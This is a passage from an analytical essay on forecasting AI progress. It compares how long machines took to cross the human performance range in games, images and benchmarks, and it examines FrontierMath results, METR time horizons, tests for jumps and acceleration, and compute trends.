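These ratios are weaker evidence about intelligence than they seem. AI Impacts acknowledges that Shockley's best researchers may have had better training, more persistence or a mix of unrelated talents. Its deeper caveat is that new harmful mutations arise in every generation and selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in ability whether brains were easy or hard to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, which is no reason to think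 that turning a dead mind into a living one is a small engineering job.

Given this caveat, Yudkowsky can't infer from the similarity of human brains that machines will cross the human range quickly, and his critics can't infer from Shockley's tenfold gap that the crossing will be slow. The history of machines that have crossed the range is better evidence of how long it takes.

### Crossing times in games and images

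AI Impacts first compiled rough figures for a few tasks. Chess programs took about forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Draughts programs took about forty years to go from challenging a respectable amateur in 1952 to reaching world class with Chinook in 1994. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI went from the lower end of champion level to beating the world's best in two or three years, but champions are a small part of the human range, and AI Impacts guessed that crossing all of it would have taken at least a decade.

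The project published more careful case studies in 2020, and most of them also estimate how long machines took to reach beginner level.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | before 1987–2017 |
| Draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | 1956–1994 |
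| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years | 1998–2018 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | over 14 years | 3 years | 2012–2015 |

The chess figure grew because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a wider range. The range starts at a rating of 800, which a program had in 1957, and ends at the highest human rating, which the program Rybka 1.2 passed in 2006 with a rating of 2902. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

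Chess programs improved at about the same rate after passing the world champions as they had in the decades before. From 1957 to 2006 the best programs gained 2,102 rating points, or 43 a year. From 2006 to July 2020 the top rating rose to 3558, a gain of 47 points a year. The 1957 rating is uncertain because AI Impacts couldn't trace its source, but a moderate error there wouldn't change the conclusion.

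The end points are less clear-cut in the other games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May and a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. In draughts, Chinook never defeated the champion Marion Tinsley. They drew six games in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). The StarCraft figure in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) stops at DeepMind's 5–0 win over a strong professional who had finished around 13th in that year's championship standings. Whether the program was better than people also depends on whether the rules let it give commands faster than a human hand can.

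Yudkowsky drew the human range as small relative to the distance below it. Comparing the second and third columns of the table tests this claim. In chess and StarCraft, machines spent almost no time below the range and decades inside it, the reverse of what he drew. Only ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into categories, fits his drawing.

ImageNet is also the case with the thinnest human data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the bottom of the range on five volunteers, who took the test under varying conditions and had a median accuracy of 81%, and the top on one annotator, who had practised on the categories and got 5.1% wrong. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, argues that people lose points mainly on fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog. In a later study that allowed several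 labels per picture and scored ordinary objects separately, the median person got 99% on these objects and the best model got 95%. So machines may have passed people at naming dog breeds in 2015 while still trailing them at recognising ordinary objects. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examined the 2012 program that began this three-year crossing and found no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

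In medicine, too, it is hard to date when machines reached expert level. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that software started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it, but dates the two events to 1996 and 2016, which are twenty years apart. Even 2016 may be too early for ordinary clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later trial of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of the cases they should have, and most were no better than the human graders.

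Yudkowsky's defenders have a fair objection to the evidence from board games, which is that most of the gap between a chess beginner and a grandmaster comes from training, whereas the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in natural ability. Among people who had all studied chess equally hard, the range would be narrower and machines would have crossed it in less time. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason. The records aren't enough to tell how differently, because nobody measured how well the beginners could have played after training. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds that developers compare machines only with experts on some tasks, so there is no record of when machines passed beginners.

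### Placing people on the benchmark scale

Language models let researchers study this question in many subjects at once. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the scale that Ho and colleagues had built for AI models and benchmarks. The researchers collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted them into groups, and entered each group as though it were another model. The program then estimated each group's capability as it does a model's.

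The groups are average humans (such as crowd workers recruited online), skilled generalists (who have advanced education in another subject), domain experts (mostly people with doctorates in the subject), and top performers (such as olympiad medallists). The researchers also added committees of experts, using majority votes or team scores.

The analysis excludes eight of the 38 benchmarks because their designers had looked for questions that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as common-sense puzzles. Such questions break the assumption that a single difficulty scale applies to everyone. With all 38 included, average humans scored above domain experts, because the average humans had mostly taken the common-sense tests and the experts the hard scientific ones. Dropping the eight is defensible, but it means the result covers only technical and scientific questions, where AI is strongest.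 It also shifts the scale slightly, so GPT-5 scores 2.81 here and 2.65 in the original.

| Group | Capability | Human scores used | Date when leading models crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 2 or 3 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 2 | no date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (forecast) |

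The gap between the average human (0.55) and a domain expert (2.54) is 1.99 units, and the leading models crossed it in 29 months. The gap between a domain expert and a top performer (4.53) is also 1.99 units. The October 2027 forecast extends the past rate, about 0.82 units a year, for another 29 months from May 2025. At that rate, going from average human to top performer would take 58 months, a little under five years.

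The crossing dates are evenly spaced because the researchers drew a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each date and took the dates where it meets each human level. Any straight line would give equal times for equal distances, so the even spacing is not a discovery about AI. At the same rate, the line reaches the expert committee's level around November 2025, which fits the researchers' remark that the models they had were approaching that level.

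The human levels are much less certain than the line. The table of human data has only 14 scores, and one of the three for average humans is from TriviaQA, which the researchers also list among the eight tests they removed. The top performer combines the scores of two different people, the best player on GeoBench (a test of working out where a photograph was taken) and a three-time olympiad gold medallist who scored 90% on a set of hard mathematics questions.

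Small differences in who took a test can shift the dates considerably. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, one group of experts scored 81.2% and another 69.7%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, those scores are 0.63 units apart, since ln(0.812 ÷ 0.188) = 1.46 and ln(0.697 ÷ 0.303) = 0.83. At the rate above, AI models take about nine months to close that gap. The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on the same test, below the 25% expected from guessing, so their result shows only that the questions were too hard for them.

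Some of the scores also don't directly measure how well people answered questions. The committee's score on a finance benchmark is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, and the experts' score on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last crossing, but the interval excludes uncertainty about where the top performer belongs on the scale. An error of half a unit there would move the date by about seven months.

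### What happened in 2026

Mathematics is the best place to check the forecast because it has the hardest benchmark and the clearest record. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A researcher in the relevant field typically needs several hours to solve a FrontierMath problem, and days for the hardest ones. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% on Tier 4 and most leading models scored zero.

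GPT-5 Pro then scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% (40 of 41 problems).

Part of the last rise came from corrections to the test. In June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI fixed or removed every problem in which it had found an error, 42% of the whole collection. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and dropped seven. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% by solving 18 of 48 problems. If models could score only on the roughly 30 problems without errors, it had solved about 60% of those. The same adjustment raises the best score of July 2025 to about 10%. Going from 10% to 98% in fourteen months is still very fast, but the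 rise was smoother than the published scores suggest.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, but the results show no sign of cheating or accidental leakage. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those Epoch AI had kept back, and GPT-5.4 Pro showed a similar pattern.

Few people expected such a rise. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled well over a hundred runs of many models on the easier tiers and found that they had solved 57% of the problems at least once. At one point, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026. They bet before the benchmark was repaired, when such a score was barely possible, but they also underestimated how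 much the models would improve at mathematics.

Machines also began to solve problems that no human had solved. An OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The release of GPT-6 Astra brought two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, and one had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood for over 80 years.

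To find out how common such successes were, Epoch AI had the mathematician Thomas Bloom choose 68 important and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. The human score on this test was zero by construction, since all the problems were open, so Astra's initial 3% is a better result than it looks next to 97.6%. Lean also makes the task harder. The unit distance proof, which takes up 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, is 1.2 million lines long in Lean.

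The forecast of October 2027 appears to have been too late by more than a year, and for mathematics that seems right. A model that improves on results specialists had worked on for decades has passed the top performer in at least some of the work, regardless of what a medallist scored on a test.

The general index doesn't show the same leap. The two fixed points of the public ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), are 20 points apart, a gain of 1.4 points a month. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, a gain of 1.2 points a month. This is close to the steady pace the forecast assumed. The forecast's line would put the leading models of September 2026 at about 3.6, above a committee of experts and 0.9 units below the top performer. The forecast was about right for technical ability on average but much too slow for mathematics.

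### One model, many gaps

Astra is uneven even within technical work. Epoch AI gives it 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. Its scores vary more between different kinds of task. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where OpenAI's previous model scored 17.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. It scored about 41% on two tests of professional work, AutomationBench and OpenAI's own data-science tasks.

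People's abilities are also uneven, but more predictably so. Someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can nearly always answer a common-sense question about time or space, whereas AI models often fail at things that people find easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model tested on analogue clocks read them correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks.

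The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) shows the unevenness in forecasts. In January its author made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, and in August she scored them. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics, where several systems got perfect marks at that summer's olympiad, and roughly on track in video and logistics. She found no clear public case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and was sure that none had organised a wedding for a hundred guests.

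With gaps like these, the date when AI reaches human level depends on the mix of tasks in the average. For example, average people look stronger than experts if the average includes the eight benchmarks that the human-baseline study removed. Without those benchmarks, AI had passed average people by the end of 2022. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows where AI stands relative to people in general. The researchers are working on a version with several scales of difficulty, which should help, though it will give several gaps instead of one.

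The human scores make the comparison even less reliable, because they come from studies that differ in time limits, pay, access to tools and number of participants. Experts also rarely take the easy tests, and average people rarely take the hard ones. The committee's FrontierMath score came from a contest in which teams of strong undergraduates and specialists had four and a half hours and internet access, and together solved 35% of the problems. Many of those problems take a researcher longer than the contest allowed. Scoring above 35% is an achievement for a model, but it only means beating good mathematicians under that time limit, and they would surely do better with a month.

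A reader of the study objected that AI can't have passed average humans, generalists and experts when all of them still have jobs. The researchers answered that they meant only that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models. Both are right, because the tests consist of closed questions with known answers and leave out the ambiguity, negotiation and months of follow-up that make up much of an expert's work.

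Uneven skills explain much of the difference between how AI systems score on tests and how well they do jobs. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and an AI system does nine of them correctly 99% of the time and the tenth 50% of the time. Its average score is 94%, but it completes the job only 0.99⁹ × 0.5 = 46% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect raises that to just 50%, whereas improving the weak step to 90% raises it to 82%, although the average score rises by only four points. If the last weak skill improves late, an employer might therefore find the system of little use one year and very useful the next, even if its test scores cross the human range gradually.

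### What the record does to each side

Leading models took 29 months to get from average human to domain expert on technical tests, which is evidence against the idea that AI would pass from the village idiot to Einstein in days or weeks. Companies released many intermediate models along the way, and these were useful long before they matched the best people, which fits Christiano's prediction. By May 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, when by the straight-line estimate it was still more than a unit short of the top performer.

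But board games have also been a poor guide. AI Impacts concluded from them that machines need something on the order of decades to cross the human range, whereas on technical tests the crossing from average to top looks set to take about five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess. AI researchers had been working since the 1950s before their systems matched the average person on these tests, so the human range does look fairly narrow by comparison. This supports Yudkowsky's drawing only in part, because developers in the 2020s had vastly more money and computing power than their predecessors and got more done in a year.

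The chimpanzee argument is harder to evaluate, because data from inside the human range can't rule out a secret sauce somewhere above human level. But in those data, AI went from average to expert performance, and beyond it in mathematics, without any single step that looks like the one between chimpanzees and people. That makes the analogy a weaker reason to expect such a step later.

Individual skills have improved much faster than the average. AI models went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in fourteen months, and OpenAI's models made a similar jump on ARC-AGI-3 within a single generation. A forecaster worried about a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software or doing AI research, should measure how long machines take to cross the human range for that ability, because the five-year average could be badly wrong for it.

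## Testing a capability record for jumps and acceleration

A model may score above the trend because of luck, a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. All three look the same when the model is released, so telling them apart requires a way to measure how far the score is above the trend, and then results from later models.

### How early did it come?

AI Impacts measures a jump by how far ahead of schedule it arrived. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) amounts to this calculation:

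jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so the record jumped 95 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was so clear that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

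*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps: an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a new superconductor. The researchers had picked trends they suspected of jumping, so 12 in 38 is more like an upper limit than a typical rate.

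Most of the jumps were in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends for such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Even a huge jump can be narrow. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of short messages about 2,000 years ahead of its trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. One AI benchmark resembles a product feature, while an index of many benchmarks, such as the ECI, is closer to overall performance. This suggests that single tests will jump more often than the ECI, and in 2026 FrontierMath Tier 4 did rise far more steeply than the index.

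Some jumps were also predictable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could cross the ocean, and then they beat ships by a factor of about four. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have foreseen the missile's jump in the same way.

The size of a jump, measured in years ahead of trend, depends on which past rate the forecaster extends. The ECI has been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and by 6 points a year among models without this training. A model 8 points above trend is about 7 months early at 14 points a year (8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years) and 16 months early at 6 points a year (8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 years). The size also depends on the shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years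 early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years early on a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier ships better.

AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump, ten years of progress at the previous rate, is far too high for language models. At their recent pace, they would take a little under five years to go from average human to top performer on technical tests, so a model that covered the whole distance in a single step wouldn't qualify. For takeoff, it makes more sense to measure a jump by how many months of warning it removes.

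### Noise, a jump or a new slope

The scores of later models show which explanation was right. If the model was 8 points above the trend of 14 points a year because of measurement error, the next models should be back near the line. If there was a one-off jump, they should stay about 8 points above it. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year about seven months before the model came out, the gap should keep widening.

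| Explanation | Lead at release | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8 points | about 0 | about 0 |
| One-off jump | 8 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| Slope doubles | 8 points | 15 points | 22 points |

Real records are messier, since each later model has its own error and a jump can come with a change of slope. Fifteen of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' collection had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster who confirms a jump should also raise their estimate of the chance of faster progress afterwards.

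### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

A plot is a poor way to find acceleration because a flexible curve can always bend to fit the last few points. Epoch AI's April 2026 study avoided this problem by judging curves on later data. Its four records were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

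The researchers first prepared four versions of each record. One kept only models that beat every earlier model, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day. One carried the best score forward, and the other drew a line from each new best score to the next, which keeps a cluster of releases from being mistaken for faster progress.

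They then fitted eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time in years. Two others allowed the slope to change. One had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the other had a single break placed where it best fitted the data. The remaining five bend upwards at different rates: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b* ÷ (*t*₀ − *t*), reaches infinity at the date *t*₀.

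The researchers first fitted each curve to only four or five observations, then added the rest one at a time. They chose the curve that predicted the next six months with the smallest average error. Finally, they removed observations one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether that choice changed.

Three of the four records had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted those three best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth record, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't concentrated on in training. But its record includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change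 could easily go undetected.

Two straight lines imply that progress changed pace once and then continued at a steady rate, while a hyperbola implies that it keeps speeding up. The study couldn't fully separate these very different takeoffs, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The researchers also chose where to divide the two lines knowing what had happened in 2024, which gave that model an advantage over curves fitted without that information.

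The cause of the change is uncertain too. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same trends, dates the faster progress on the ECI to early 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI accepts that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that happened within a few months. Companies were also using more computing power to answer each question and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

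The newer data favour a single change of pace. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Two years is long enough for strong hyperbolic growth to be visible, but scatter in the scores could still mask a gentle hyperbolic curve. Linear growth on the ECI also doesn't necessarily mean that ability grew at a constant rate, because the scale's spacing is partly a choice.

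### From seven months towards four

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. People now often quote four. Some of that change reflects faster progress, but much of it comes from which models and tasks METR counted. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both versions of the task suite:

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
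|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old scores for the models from before 2023. Dropping those early models cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 165 on the original tasks. Switching to the enlarged suite cuts it again, to 131 days, although the models are mostly the same. So about half of the fall from 196 to 131 days came from changing the tasks.

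The estimates for two models show how this happened. The original tasks gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, a difference of 5.7 doublings. The enlarged suite gave them 3.5 and 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings, although the models and the time between their releases were the same. METR thinks the new suite is better, so the shorter doubling time is probably more accurate, but forecasters shouldn't treat the whole revision as evidence that AI progress sped up.

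Short windows add further uncertainty. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might get companies to an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he saw no very large jumps, even though several companies had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

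A later fit, which Poleg reports from METR's results file with models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. The 129-day figure is the best one to use for recent progress. At that rate, the horizon grows about 7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold for a doubling time of 196 days and 17-fold for 89 days. The 89-day estimate starts in 2024 and depends on few models, so it is a poor basis for forecasting several years ahead.

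Extending any of these lines to horizons of months is also difficult because researchers could reasonably choose quite different long tasks and get different trends. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a jump of four months.

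A single model provides little evidence about the slope of a new trend. Anthropic estimated that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Most of the difference arises because both estimates end at the same data point, and the later start spreads the gain over fewer months.

Outside estimates placed Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public scale. A reader of Todd's essay explained that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, which counted against Todd's suspicion that the two indexes disagreed because Anthropic's contained more coding tasks. The results differed mainly because people compared Mythos with different models. It was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, but those had been behind the best models from other companies.

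The public scale allows a rough check. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a line rising from there at 14 points a year reaches 159 in April 2026. The converted score for Mythos was about 161, which would put it less than two months ahead of the line, though Todd had heard that this score was slightly too high. The line reaches 165 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The public record shows neither a lasting 8-point lead nor a widening gap, but this isn't an independent test because Epoch AI fitted the slope partly to these same models.

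METR's time horizon estimate for Mythos is too imprecise to show whether capability jumped. METR tested an early version in March 2026, according to The Decoder, but the 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours covers about 11 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days, which is too wide to reveal a four-month jump. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting calculated that Mythos should have a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so only the 80% horizon would be measurable, which makes it better for detecting a jump in models this strong.

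Todd considered four explanations. The first was that Mythos was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. The second was that Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring forward gains that the next models couldn't repeat at the same pace. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. The third was that AI had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, and the fourth was that it was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought catching up and a larger training run were the most plausible explanations, and the public scores since then fit that view.

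These tests don't rule out faster progress inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found progress there at about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A company that starts behind can improve twice as fast for a while without changing the overall frontier, but once it leads, the frontier has to rise faster too. If Anthropic started at the frontier and kept gaining 28 points a year, its best public model should be about 7 points above the old trend line after six months, which would be hard to miss.

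### Release dates, missing models and full tests

Capability records use release dates, but companies finish models earlier and wait varying lengths of time to release them. If the delay is constant, the curve is shifted later but its slope is correct. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose models improve by a steady 14 points a year, and over one year companies cut the delay from six months to two. The public then sees 16 months of progress in 12, and the slope appears to be almost 19 points a year. A lengthening delay makes progress look slower and can hide a real acceleration.

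The delay between observing a model's capabilities and its release can be long compared with the trends being measured. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November. METR judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But that judgement relied mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic, so it can't be used to calculate how many months ahead of trend the model was.

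METR's public record also has gaps. As of May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Comparing the next measured model with the last one without allowing for the months between them will make ordinary progress look like a jump.

Nearly saturated tests also cause false alarms. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to 15 months of progress at the recent rate. Its 80% horizon was only about an hour, so the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons was much larger than the usual factor of four to six. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% record was still close to its earlier straight-line trend, and some thought this meant noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.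 That seems likely for Opus 4.6, although the long-run trends at the two success rates are very similar.

Most of the acceleration comes from tasks a computer can mark, and this is the hardest error to correct. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded, so, as Newsroom America notes, it is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, which is a reason to think that progress isn't confined to code. But METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. Until there is a long record of work that people have judged this way, the doubling of the ECI's slope is evidence of acceleration in technical, checkable work and only weak evidence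 about everything else.

### Is the exponential really an S-curve?

All of these tests assume that progress is steady or speeding up, but it could also be about to slow down. A sigmoid, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

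That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 0.54 minutes instead of 5.4, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error is only about 24. A curve that misses GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% has a squared error of 190. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the earlier years of exponential growth hardly affect it. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and the researchers tested it on the same data they had used to fit it.

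METR objects that the data show no slowdown in growth, and that you can't tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. Small changes in the scores can shift the estimated ceiling enormously. Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. They offered their S-curve as a plausible alternative to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

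The simple sigmoid doesn't fit later models. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one put around June 2025. The best models then had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling would be three to four hours. In December 2025, METR had already published a figure of almost five hours for Opus 4.5, though with a wide interval, and that model wasn't among the 15. Even the lower limits for Opus 4.6 and Mythos, 5.3 and 8.5 hours, are above the ceiling. The old seven-month trend was also too low. It implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos had reached at least 16 by the spring.

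Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. When the first levels off, growth in the second keeps the product rising roughly exponentially until both have levelled off. They dated the inflection in basic ability to November 2024 and the one in reasoning to June 2026, and expected a plateau soon afterwards unless developers found another breakthrough. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning can't keep expanding so quickly once it uses a large share of a company's computing power.

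No plateau had appeared by November 2026. The ECI was still rising by 14 points a year, and METR's new results still followed an exponential on checkable tasks. This counts against the predicted date of the plateau more than against the idea behind it, because a series of S-curves would produce the same trend if each new technique arrived before gains from the last one levelled off. If the exponential arises this way, sustaining it requires another source of improvement as large as reasoning every few years, or enough extra computing power to compensate.

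## Reading growth in computing power

Computing power, or compute, is easier to count than the other inputs to AI progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that model capabilities and training data aren't. Outsiders can find the chips, governments can keep them from particular buyers, and anyone with sales figures can add them up. Outsiders can also estimate how much compute a training run uses. Training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion values trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

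More compute has also reliably produced better models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would lift a score from 50% to 69%. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. But the data end in March 2025, when companies were turning to reasoning models. The formula above leaves out the extra training those models get, so compute's share may have fallen since.

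### Dating AI by the brain

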